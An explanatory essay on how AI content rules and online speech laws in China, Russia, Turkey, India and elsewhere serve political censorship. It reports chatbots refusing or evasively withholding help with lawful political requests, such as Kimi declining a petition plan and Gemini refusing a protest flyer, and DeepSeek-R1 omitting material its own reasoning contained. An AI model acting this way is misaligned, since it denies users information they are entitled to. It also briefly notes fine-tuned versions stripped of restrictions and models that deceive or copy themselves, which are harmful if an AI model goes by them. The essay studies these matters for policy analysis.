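# How AI safety content rules become instruments of political censorship

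## Rules on AI outputs and how their purpose can change

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline some requests. Governments increasingly tell developers which requests the models should decline. They usually cite widely accepted aims, such as protecting children or keeping public order, but some of the resulting rules also apply to political speech. In June 2026, Irene Khan, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned that many states use digital tools to suppress dissent, but she did not name any of them (UN News, 2026).

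*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ten models, including Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one example, a user asks Kimi for help with a peaceful and lawful petition about the government's campaign-finance rules. The user wants to recruit residents to sign at the same hour in two cities, set up tables and answer questions. When the cities are Ottawa and Calgary, in Canada, Kimi supplies a detailed plan. When they are Dalian and Xiamen, and the petition is about the Chinese government's rules, Kimi declines to help and points the user to official channels. Every other word of the request is the same, so the experiment shows that the place makes the difference, but it cannot show whether this is due to regulation, training data or the company's own caution.

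An output rule is a legal or official requirement about what an AI model may, must or must not produce. Examples include a ban on instructions for making nerve gas and a demand that a chatbot's answers be politically neutral. Political censorship is the restriction of lawful or peaceful political speech by state command or under state pressure. The definition covers peaceful speech even when it is illegal, because otherwise a government could outlaw criticism of itself and then claim that suppressing it isn't censorship.

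In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu define censorship more narrowly, as content restrictions that government regulations require companies to carry out. The wider definition also includes informal pressure, where an official's threat or request changes what a company allows without a formal order. Neither definition covers a company that avoids politics purely for commercial reasons.

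Democracies also have rules on AI outputs. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) compares six jurisdictions' rules on AI-generated content, including election material, hate speech, defamation and sexual images. The United States scored highest for protecting speech, at 93.8%, and China lowest, at 12%. The European Union, Brazil, South Korea and India fell in between.

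### Three routes to censorship

Some output rules are political from the start. China's 2023 measures on generative AI ban content "inciting subversion," among other things, and could be applied to dissent as written. As Pan and Xu describe, they extended a censorship system that already governed the internet.

In other cases, a government adopts a safety rule and officials stretch it later. They may amend the text or simply interpret it more broadly. National security law offers an older example from outside AI. Its aim of protecting the country from attack is legitimate, but South Korea used it to justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute and called for a national strike. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, rejected that justification and later cited the ruling in its *General comment No. 34* (2011).

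A government can also copy a rule from abroad for its own aims. Wording that does little harm in a country with independent courts may do a lot of damage where the regulator answers to the president, and the copying government can cite the original as a respectable precedent.

Stretching and copying are both forms of repurposing, which is the use of a rule adopted for one stated aim, such as safety, to suppress political dissent. A rule that was political from the start has not been repurposed. Careful drafting may stop an official from stretching a safety rule, but it cannot stop a government from writing a political ban. The text of an openly political rule is usually enough to show its purpose, while showing repurposing requires evidence of the original aim, the later use and a link between them, none of which Kimi's refusal provides on its own.

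The definition relies on a rule's stated aim because private intentions are hard to prove. The drawback is that a legislature may adopt a vague ban on "extremism" intending to use it against its opponents, and that use will then wrongly look like a later expansion of the rule.

### The working parts of an output rule

A rule on AI outputs can have up to seven parts, though many have fewer. Each part gives officials a different way to control speech.

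| Part | What it settles | How it can reach dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content | What the model must not produce, or which official values its answers must reflect | A term such as "social stability" can cover a petition as easily as a riot |
| Approval | Whether a provider needs official clearance before launch | Officials can hold back a service without naming a single unlawful answer |
| Test | How anyone checks that the model complies | The test questions may define the ban more exactly than the law does, and the public may never see them |
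| Penalty | What a breach costs the provider | If a missed answer brings a fine and a needless refusal costs nothing, refusing is the cheap choice |
| Market access | Whether a breach shuts the provider out of a country, an app store or state contracts | A company may give up a topic to keep its customers |
| Decision-maker | Who judges whether an output breaks the rule | A ministry may be judging criticism of itself |
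| Review | Who can overturn that judgment, and how fast | Without an appeal, a mistaken or abusive reading stands |

These parts can change separately. A government can turn a safety rule against its critics by moving decisions from a court to a ministry, or by rewriting the test questions, without changing the list of banned content, which is the part that journalists and foreign observers read. A loosely worded ban may do limited harm as long as an independent court makes the final decision. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked the European Union second of the six jurisdictions for its strong legal protection of speech, but objected to its poorly defined provisions on "systemic risk".

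### How a refusal gets into a model

A rule affects a chatbot only after a developer builds it in, and there are three main places to do so. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the techniques used in these places as defences against grave dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The same techniques can also be applied to other subjects.

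The developer can start by using keyword lists or automated classifiers to remove documents on a chosen subject from a language model's training data. A model trained without documents about an event can give users little information about it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this method is blunt. Much of the deleted material has good uses, the model may infer the missing knowledge from what remains, and a user can supply it by pasting it into the conversation.

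Fine-tuning comes later, when the developer takes a model that can already write and trains it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The developer shows the model requests paired with refusals, or collects people's ratings of its answers and rewards the kind they prefer. Both methods alter the model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing the result as a neutral core under a removable mask, because the same weights hold both the knowledge and the tendency to avoid it.

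Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check the user's request and the model's answer. They can block or replace text that the model has already written. A provider can often add or remove them without retraining the model.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, combines fine-tuning with filters. Lin explains that in the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and that the model's weights, its trained parameters, also contain restrictions. Outsiders could separate the two because R1 is open-weight. The company published the weights, so anyone can run the model without the app or modify it. Independent groups have since fine-tuned versions that answer the suppressed questions and keep their reasoning ability. With a closed model, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter or the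 weights produced a refusal. Restrictions in the weights are copied along with the model, while a filter affects only the provider's own service.

A refusal is harder to observe than a deleted post, which researchers can find and count. As Liu and colleagues point out, only the user who made the request sees the refusal, and there is no fixed set of items to check, because the restriction applies to every request and every way of phrasing it. Sometimes even the user loses the record. Pan and Xu found that certain prompts led Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, to suggest changing the subject, after which the earlier conversation disappeared from the chat history.

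Many restricted answers do not look like refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat Taiwan's sovereignty, found both "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, and "soft" censorship, an evasive reply that withholds the requested help without openly refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, compared the model's written-out reasoning with its final answers on the 99 topics with the most entries in a dataset of censored articles. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the prompt's keywords than the answer did. This gap may exaggerate the suppression, because reasoning often restates the question, but it suggests that the model had relevant material and left it out of the answer.

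False answers are even harder to interpret. Pan and Xu record a Chinese model describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Either a restriction or an ordinary error caused by sparse training data could produce that answer, and a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect either. Company documents do not settle such cases. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues looked at eight leading providers and found that none disclosed its training datasets or the details of its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. Researchers therefore have to rely on how models behave, which is why paired requests like the two petitions are useful.

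### The Article 19(3) test

Many rules on AI outputs are defensible, and human rights law has a test for limits on speech. Article 19 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. The person using the chatbot holds that right, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can have free speech. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so the test is more a standard for assessing Chinese rules than a binding obligation.

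Article 19(3) allows a limit on expression only under conditions that the UN Human Rights Committee spells out. The limit must be provided by a law that is public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and that law may not give officials unfettered discretion. The limit must serve a legitimate aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so the state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

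The committee also requires authorities to apply a restriction only for the purpose set out in law. Using a safety rule against critics therefore breaches the covenant, even if the rule's wording is faultless.

A rule against sexual deepfakes shows how the test works. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* cites news reports that Grok, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, generated sexualised fake images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Regulators in Britain, Brazil, India and elsewhere responded using existing laws. A new rule could forbid AI services to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It would pass the first step because developers can tell what it covers, and it would protect the rights of the people in the images.

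Necessity is harder to establish, because a milder measure is to leave the model alone, delete the images and punish the users who asked for them. Just Security responds that deletion removes one image at a time while the tool keeps producing more, so the control has to prevent the images from being generated. That argument is convincing for this harm. Proportionality depends on how much else the rule blocks. A bar on these images restricts almost no public debate, but an order to close the whole chatbot would be open to the committee's objection to generic bans on entire sites and systems.

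If the legislature extends the rule to images that "degrade public officials or mislead the public", and the regulator applies it to a caricature of a minister, the rule fails on precision, because "degrade" and "mislead" leave the developer guessing and the regulator free to choose. It may well pass on aim, since reputation and public order are both on the list. Almost any government can name a listed aim, so this test alone stops very little. The extension fails on necessity. The state would have to connect a cartoon to a specific threat, and the UN Human Rights Committee places a particularly high value on open debate about public figures, including heads of state. The covenant also does not permit a general ban on erroneous opinions.

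Just Security lists targeted disinformation, along with malware and instructions for dangerous substances, among the capabilities that regulators might treat the same way next. It attributes the speed of the Grok response to the fact that everyone already agreed about the harm, but there is no such agreement on which political claims count as disinformation. The article also argues that X should apply its blocks to users worldwide, which for contested political material would impose one regulator's judgment on everyone.

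Even a well-drafted rule creates a further problem when a model applies it. The committee expects a state to justify a restriction in specific and individual terms, but once a developer has fine-tuned a model to follow a ban, no official considers the individual request. The user who wanted help with a petition in Dalian has no decision to appeal, and a court has no reasons to examine.

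## How older speech laws were widened, copied and applied to chatbots

Most rules on AI outputs are too new to have produced many court cases. Laws on what people may post online are older, and police reports, judgments and prosecution counts show how officials have used them. Many of these laws had aims that few people would dispute, such as stopping dangerous hoaxes or hate speech.

### From fines to prison in Russia

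On 18 March 2019, President Vladimir Putin signed two laws on online speech, one against false news and one against posts that disrespect the state. Offenders faced fines rather than criminal sentences, according to Meduza's *Online is three times as dangerous as offline* (2019). The false-news law had a limit that looks sensible. Its definition, quoted in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), covers false reports only if they endanger life, health or property, make mass disorder possible, or could disrupt services such as transport, banks and energy supply.

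The first person known to face the law was Elena Kalinina, an activist in Arkhangelsk, in northern Russia. She had used the social network VKontakte to announce a landfill protest that the city had not permitted. According to Meduza's *Russia has started enforcing its ban on ‘fake news’* (2019), the police reasoned that demonstrations should not take place without a permit, so the time and place she published were false. Yet the protest did take place, and Amnesty International's *Russia* notes that the official document accusing her of spreading false information recorded it.

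The police reached this result without any amendment to the law. Instead of asking whether the announcement was accurate, they asked whether the event was legal, and on that reading any call for a banned protest is false news.

Other early cases also concerned politics. In October 2019 a Moscow court fined the online outlet Moment Istiny 200,000 rubles, about $3,100, over interviews about that summer's opposition rallies. It was the first such fine on an online news outlet, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Doles Out First ‘Fake News’ Fine Over Moscow Protest Interviews* (2019). By late September, the human rights group Agora had counted 23 fines under the companion law on disrespect, and 18 of them concerned Putin, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. The people most likely to face prosecution lived outside Moscow and were neither activists nor public figures.

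In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's parliament added Article 207.3 to the criminal code. It punishes spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. Unlike the 2019 definition, the basic offence does not require any danger to life or public order.

The words "knowingly false" could also have limited the law, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the speaker knew, but they did not protect Igor Korotkov, a resident of Adygea in southern Russia. He had posted a video titled "Ukraine: Putin's Defeat" in a WhatsApp group, and argued that the information could not be deliberately false because nobody had refuted it. The court still treated the video as fake, according to Dosh's *A resident of Adygea was fined for an anti-war video*. People can also be prosecuted years after they post.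 In May 2026 a St Petersburg court was hearing a case against Sergey Suptelya, a state land registry employee, over an October 2022 comment about the situation in the border city of Belgorod, according to OVD-Info (2026), a Russian group that tracks political prosecutions.

OVD-Info has counted at least 902 people facing criminal cases over anti-war statements, according to Dosh. False-information charges were the most common (285 people), ahead of justifying terrorism (175) and "discrediting" the army (172). Memorial, which has recorded no acquittals, counts at least 4,029 people since 2022 in its report *Four Years into the Full-Scale War* (2026). Its figure is much higher because it includes every politically motivated charge connected with the war, in Russia and in the occupied territories.

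Russian prosecutors have since come to rely less on false-information charges and more on heavier ones. Dmitry Anisimov, OVD-Info's press secretary, says in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Political prosecutions in Russia rose by a third in early 2026* (2026) that prosecutions for publicly justifying terrorism have climbed since 2024. He calls the line between the charges "blurry at best", but the terrorism charge carries a heavier penalty. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) found fewer politically motivated criminal cases that year, but the average sentence had risen from six years in 2021 to eight. Counting only false-information cases would therefore give the wrong impression that Russia was becoming more lenient.

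The 2019 law was clearly repurposed. Its definition was aimed at dangers to the public, but the police report on Kalinina documents a different use. Article 207.3 is harder to classify because it governs what people may say about an ongoing war, so it was political from the start.

### Who decides what is false in Turkey and Singapore

In October 2022, Turkey's parliament created the offence of "publicly spreading misleading information", Article 217/A of the penal code. The same bill extended the Press Law's protection to internet news sites, according to MLSA, a Turkish association that monitors press freedom cases. Bianet's *Disinformation law used against 83 journalists since 2022* reports that parliament passed the offence with assurances that it would not apply to journalists. By April 2026, 83 journalists had faced the accusation 114 times in total.

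The offence covers false information that could cause public fear or disrupt order, and carries one to three years in prison. Media Freedom Rapid Response's *Turkey* (2026), a joint statement by press freedom groups, objects that the text does not clearly define untrue information or say what kind of content threatens security. One prosecuted journalist told the groups that the authorities can treat anything not from the government as false.

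Several of the cases in the statement concern ordinary reporting. İsmail Arı, a newspaper reporter, was jailed pending trial after an article about financial mismanagement at public foundations. He said his information had long been public. A court sentenced another journalist, Zafer Arapkirli, to two and a half years over a post that condemned jihadist attacks on Alawite settlements in Syria. In İzmir, police detained Turgay Kılıç for sharing screenshots of threats against local schools, after two attacks on schools elsewhere in the country. The state's professed concern about public fear is most plausible in Kılıç's case, since the screenshots could have alarmed parents. But the threats were already circulating on Telegram, and parents had good reason to want to know about them.

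Turkish authorities opened 4,590 investigations and jailed 33 people in the first two years of the country's disinformation law, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey launches thousands of investigations under ‘disinformation law’*. The yearly figures in the same article add up to 4,188, and the justice ministry has not published statistics, so the exact number is uncertain. Journalists make up only a small part of the total. Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that a journalists' union also lists trade unionists, environmental activists, opposition youth groups and retirees protesting against poverty among the targets. The law therefore reached dissent well beyond the press, but the list does not show what share of the investigations involved dissent, and some of the people investigated may well have spread harmful hoaxes. The Constitutional Court refused to annul the law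 in 2023.

Unlike Turkey, which relies on prosecutors, Singapore relies on ministers to enforce its 2019 law on online falsehoods. A minister who considers a statement of fact false can order a platform to publish a correction or cut off access to the statement. A correction is milder because readers can still see the original and judge for themselves. But ministers may be judging criticism of their own government. Mchangama and Fiss describe an early warning sign from before the law passed, when the ruling party's policy forum submitted a critical Human Rights Watch report on Singapore's limits on speech as an example of a deliberate falsehood.

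The first correction order, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition party member, over a Facebook post about the government's influence on state investment companies. Recipients can appeal to the High Court only after asking the minister to withdraw the order, and the correction stays up in the meantime. During an election campaign, a correction that stays up for two weeks may matter more than a later court ruling.

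### Germany's takedown law and its imitators

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million registered users. When users flagged content, the networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" material within 24 hours and other unlawful material within seven days, or risk fines of up to 50 million euros. The law made private companies enforce existing speech laws, including those against insult and defamation, but created no new speech crimes.

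NetzDG's effects in Germany seem to have been modest. YouTube received 304,425 complaints in the first half of 2019 and removed or blocked less than a quarter of the reported content, and Mchangama and Fiss doubted that the law had dramatically changed online freedom there. They were more worried about other countries. Writing for Justitia, a Danish think tank, they looked for newer laws and bills that made platforms answerable for users' posts in a broadly similar way, and recorded whether anyone had mentioned NetzDG in the text or the debate. They found such laws or bills in 13 countries and the European Union. All of the countries except Australia, India, Kenya and Vietnam had cited the German law as an inspiration or justification.

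A year later, Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) added 11 countries in a follow-up under the same title. Only four of these had cited NetzDG: Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey. Nigeria and Cambodia were linked indirectly through Singapore, whose government had cited the German law, and the other five were linked only by similar content. With Egypt, which joined the original list later, the total came to 25 countries, but only about half had demonstrably cited the German law. Some of the other matches are very weak. Mali's law makes service providers monitor their systems for illegal activity, and Cambodia began drafting its law in 2010, seven years before NetzDG existed.

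A direct citation can also be misleading, because a government may rely on another country's reputation more than on its rules. When Malaysia passed a law against fake news in 2018, its communications minister said that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law", although NetzDG does not specifically cover fake news. In Venezuela, a senior member of the constitutional assembly praised Germany's fines for platforms. The Venezuelan law then gave platforms six hours to remove hateful content and made individual users liable to 10 to 20 years in prison.

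These governments might have censored the internet anyway, and Mchangama and Fiss accept that several of them already had harsh laws. Vietnam had been imprisoning bloggers, some for 20 years or more. Turkey has been able to block web pages on national security grounds since 2015, under Article 8/A of its internet law. Mchangama and Alkiviadou add that it would be misleading to blame Germany for the laws of authoritarian states. The two studies list only countries that adopted or proposed such laws and don't compare them with similar countries that ignored the German example, so we can't tell from these lists whether NetzDG increased censorship anywhere.

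There is better evidence that NetzDG influenced the form of censorship. Members of Russia's ruling party submitted a bill on 12 July 2017, less than two weeks after Germany adopted NetzDG. The bill set a 24-hour deadline for removing content and referred to the German precedent, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence. It also illustrates a wider move from punishing authors to making companies police them. Vietnam made the same move in its 2018 cybersecurity law, though it did not cite NetzDG. A platform can filter everyone's posts, including those of far more bloggers than courts could try. A chatbot's developer has even more control because it decides what the model will write.

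Governments also used the German example to answer critics. When journalists and lawyers objected to Russia's 2019 law on false news, the Kremlin replied that many countries, including European ones, regulated the matter "fairly harshly". The senator behind Nigeria's 2019 bill on internet falsehoods named Singapore, Britain and the European Union among his models, and had to deny plagiarising the Singaporean law.

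Some of the imitations did not last. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of the French version in 2020. Malaysia repealed its law after a change of government. Before the repeal, a court had convicted a man for claiming in a video that the police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting, while the police said they took eight.

### Turkish courts and Grok

Turkey acted against a chatbot without needing a law on AI. Grok answers questions in public posts on X, and in July 2025 it produced offensive replies about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan when users asked certain questions in Turkish. On 9 July, at the request of the Ankara prosecutor's office, the city's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked about 50 posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities cited laws that make it a crime, punishable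 by up to four years in prison, to insult the president, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk or religious values. The request for the block, however, was made under the internet law, on the grounds of a threat to public order, according to The Independent.

Transport Minister Abdulkadir Uraloğlu said that the government would ban Grok completely if necessary. According to Daily Sabah, he argued that AI acts within the limits its makers set, so it was unacceptable for it to insult people on request. He has a point about responsibility, since xAI controls how Grok behaves. But if an insult law is already too broad for people, applying it to software does not narrow it.

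It is unclear what xAI changed because of the order. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI promised to remove "inappropriate posts" and said it had acted to ban hate speech. The statement did not mention Turkey or Erdoğan. Grok was also facing criticism at the time for antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler, which could equally explain the change. Grok told Global Voices that it was still available to Turkish users, with "a bit more caution", but a chatbot's account of its own treatment is poor evidence of what its developer did.

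According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*, courts blocked four Grok posts in February 2025, before the July order that news reports described as Turkey's first against an AI chatbot. The posts were about claims that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without taking the required exam. Expression Interrupted, a press freedom monitor, found the earlier order in a later analysis. By August 2026, three more cases had followed, concerning alleged stock market manipulation, an academic appointment and fake diplomas.

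The four cases discovered later are more troubling than the July order. Insults to a president at least involve reputation, which Article 19(3) accepts as a reason to restrict speech. The four cases concerned possible misconduct by officials and people close to them, and the courts cited national security and public order. An allegation about a skipped exam may be false, and the relative could sue over it, but it is hard to see how it threatens national security.

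In the stock market case, an Istanbul court blocked Grok's answers alongside human speech. Its order of 18 December 2025 covered 177 news reports and social media posts about the allegations against Batuhan Mumcu, a deputy minister of culture. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* lists Grok's answers among the blocked items, together with posts by an opposition member of parliament and the domain of a news website. An appeals court upheld the block on a news website, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish appeals court upholds block on news website over deputy minister coverage*. The website's lawyers said that they had exhausted the ordinary remedies and would turn to the Constitutional Court.

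In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A. X did not carry out the order, and the account remained accessible in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. A company can sometimes ignore a court order, but it may risk the complete ban that Uraloğlu threatened.

Blocking posts is also a clumsy way to control a model, because it hides particular answers from readers in Turkey but doesn't stop another user from asking the same question and getting a new answer. Courts could block Grok's answers individually only because Grok publishes them on X, where each post has its own address. A private conversation with another chatbot has no public address to block, so a court would have to block the whole service or make the developer change the model. Faruk Çayır, a Turkish lawyer, has warned that stopping AI systems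 from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

### India's advisory on untested models

India's government had pressured a developer a year earlier, without going to court. In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been accused of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on current events and political topics.

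On 1 March, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India. Two weeks later, a revised version dropped the permission requirement but still told platforms to label such models. The ministry had good reason for concern, since unreliable models do mislead people and a general election was weeks away. But the advisory followed a dispute about a single answer, and a permission requirement would have given officials influence over every later answer. The ministry dropped the requirement too soon for anyone to see how officials would have used that influence. Before the advisory, a minister's public criticism had already led Google to promise to fix Gemini, which is an example of informal pressure.

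India still had no dedicated AI law in October 2025. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues warn that the general laws it applies instead could lead platforms to remove lawful speech and let officials enforce the rules selectively. One of those laws, Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, lets the government order platforms to block content. In early 2026, users of X and Meta's platforms reported that posts and accounts had become unavailable in India after such orders. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) reports that X's automated notices attributed the blocks to a legal demand from the information technology ministry. These reports concerned posts by people, but Grok's public answers are also posts on X, so the ministry could probably block them under the same power.

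### Poland, South Korea and Thailand

Politicians in democracies have also objected to insults from chatbots. In July 2025, Grok published posts that offended Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, responded that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence" (Index on Censorship, 2025). His argument leaves out Grok's readers, who have a right to receive information under Article 19. Poland took its complaint to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's law on large platforms.

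South Korea relies on defamation law. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues find that its strict application has curtailed online speech, including AI-generated content. The law has a legitimate aim in protecting people from false accusations, but it can also punish true statements unless the speaker made them solely in the public interest. That exception would be hard for a provider to build into a model because it depends on each user's motive. Brazil was still debating an AI bill in October 2025. The bill names freedom of expression as a guiding principle, but critics say its definitions are vague.

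A national law can also show up in a model's answers without a known official order. Researchers for the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer to use in protests against the King of Thailand (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Gemini refused, citing Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to the monarchy. The researchers had sent the request from Australia, where that law does not apply. They could not determine why Gemini refused, and they warn that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

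## How China puts political and safety bans in one list

Turkey and India used existing laws against chatbots, but China has written rules specifically for them. The first were the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and universities that do not offer the technology to the public.

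### Article 4 of the Interim Measures

Article 4 sets the content rules in five clauses, which apply to both providers and users. In AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the first clause requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It then bans content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence bans terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and fake and harmful information.

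The second clause requires measures against discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, faith, sex, age or health. The third protects intellectual property and trade secrets and forbids unfair competition. The fourth protects other people's health, reputation and privacy, and the fifth calls for transparency, accuracy and reliability.

In its first clause, the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), uses the words "must not generate" for content that harms the national image and for obscene content, but it requires only "effective measures" to prevent discrimination. A developer that had tried hard to remove bias could cite that effort in its defense after a biased answer. Under this wording, it would have no such defense for an obscene answer or one that harms the national image.

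Article 14 gives providers the same duties for all illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must act against that user, for instance by suspending the account, and report that too. The same rules cover a user who makes obscene images and one who drafts a leaflet for Tibetan independence. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, point out that the measures give users no stated way to appeal when a provider cuts off their access.

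### What a developer can know in advance

The first clause covers only content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, but those laws are broad too. Ge Chen, the legal scholar who wrote the China chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, finds that officials interpret terms such as "public order" and "social morality" broadly. According to Chen, no Chinese court has ever weighed the constitutional guarantee of free speech against another legal interest. Developers therefore have no case law showing where a ban stops.

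"Inciting subversion" is at least a known crime. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for it, based on essays and a manifesto that called for multi-party democracy. A developer can infer that a model should not write such a manifesto, but it is much less clear whether the model may explain what Liu's manifesto argued.

The other terms are harder to pin down:

- **National unity** can cover calls for independence in Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang, but also a factual answer about how Taiwan governs itself.
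- **Social stability** can cover a strike or a rumour about a failing bank. Whether an answer undermines stability depends on what people do after reading it, which a developer cannot foresee.
- **The nation's image** has no obvious limit, because accurate information about pollution or corruption can damage it as much as a lie can.
- **Core socialist values** are an official list of twelve, including democracy, freedom, patriotism and the rule of law. Read literally, a speech in favour of free elections would uphold at least two of them. The Communist Party's interpretation decides what the words mean, so a developer has to follow the Party's current position.

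A ban on discrimination also produces hard cases, but the second clause lists the characteristics it protects, so a developer can ask a model the same question about men and women and compare the answers. There is no similar test for the national image unless someone first decides how China should be portrayed.

The measures initially gave developers no benchmarks or testing procedures, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). TC260, a technical committee that writes standards for the CAC, supplied them several months later.

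### The 31 risks in the national standard

TC260's work led to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the filing procedure that public services must complete before launch. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, mostly uses "safety", on the grounds that the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese authors' own English title uses "security". Zou and Zhang quote a related TC260 framework from 2024 that warns of threats to citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security", all of which fall under *anquan*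 in Chinese.

Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both food safety and national security without confusing the two. The shared word makes it easier to combine the subjects, but the drafters still chose what to put on the list. A reader who sees "AI safety" in an English title has to check the contents.

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Risks | What it contains |
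|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism or harm to unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or pornography; false and harmful information; other content the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, breaching business ethics, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
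| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, misuse of a person's likeness, damage to reputation or honour, breaches of privacy, misuse of personal information, other |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine, counselling and finance |

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or harm to stability. But "extremism", "false and harmful information" and the item for other prohibited content can also cover political speech. The first category treats pornography and violence as breaches of socialist values, which puts them under the same heading as criticism of the state. The descriptions repeat Article 4 almost word for word, so they give developers no definition of phrases such as "harming the national image".

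The list affects how developers measure safety and select training data. The standard sets a minimum share of answers that must contain none of the 31 risks. An answer that embarrasses the government and one that encourages an eating disorder both count as failures. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model protects its users' health, because it could partly reflect political caution. Developers must also reject a training source if too much of its content falls under the first four categories combined, so a news archive critical of the government and a pornography site can fail the same check.

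The standard omits some dangers that Western developers regard as central to AI safety. CSET traces the standard to a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. In that document, TC260 also told developers to pay attention to long-term risks from advanced AI, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. The draft national standard of May 2024 omitted this passage, and none of the 31 risks in the final text covers these dangers.

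Chinese officials do pay some attention to the risk of AI acting outside human control. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The report includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. But the standard behind the filing procedure lists harm to the national image as a safety risk and leaves out a model copying itself.

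### The 2026 rules on human-like services

China's rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, are a better test of whether political and safety bans belong together, because most of their text deals with non-political harms. The rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools.

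Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's or guardian's consent before offering any other companion service to a child under 14. If a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The service must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and stop promptly when they ask to leave. Providers also need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations.

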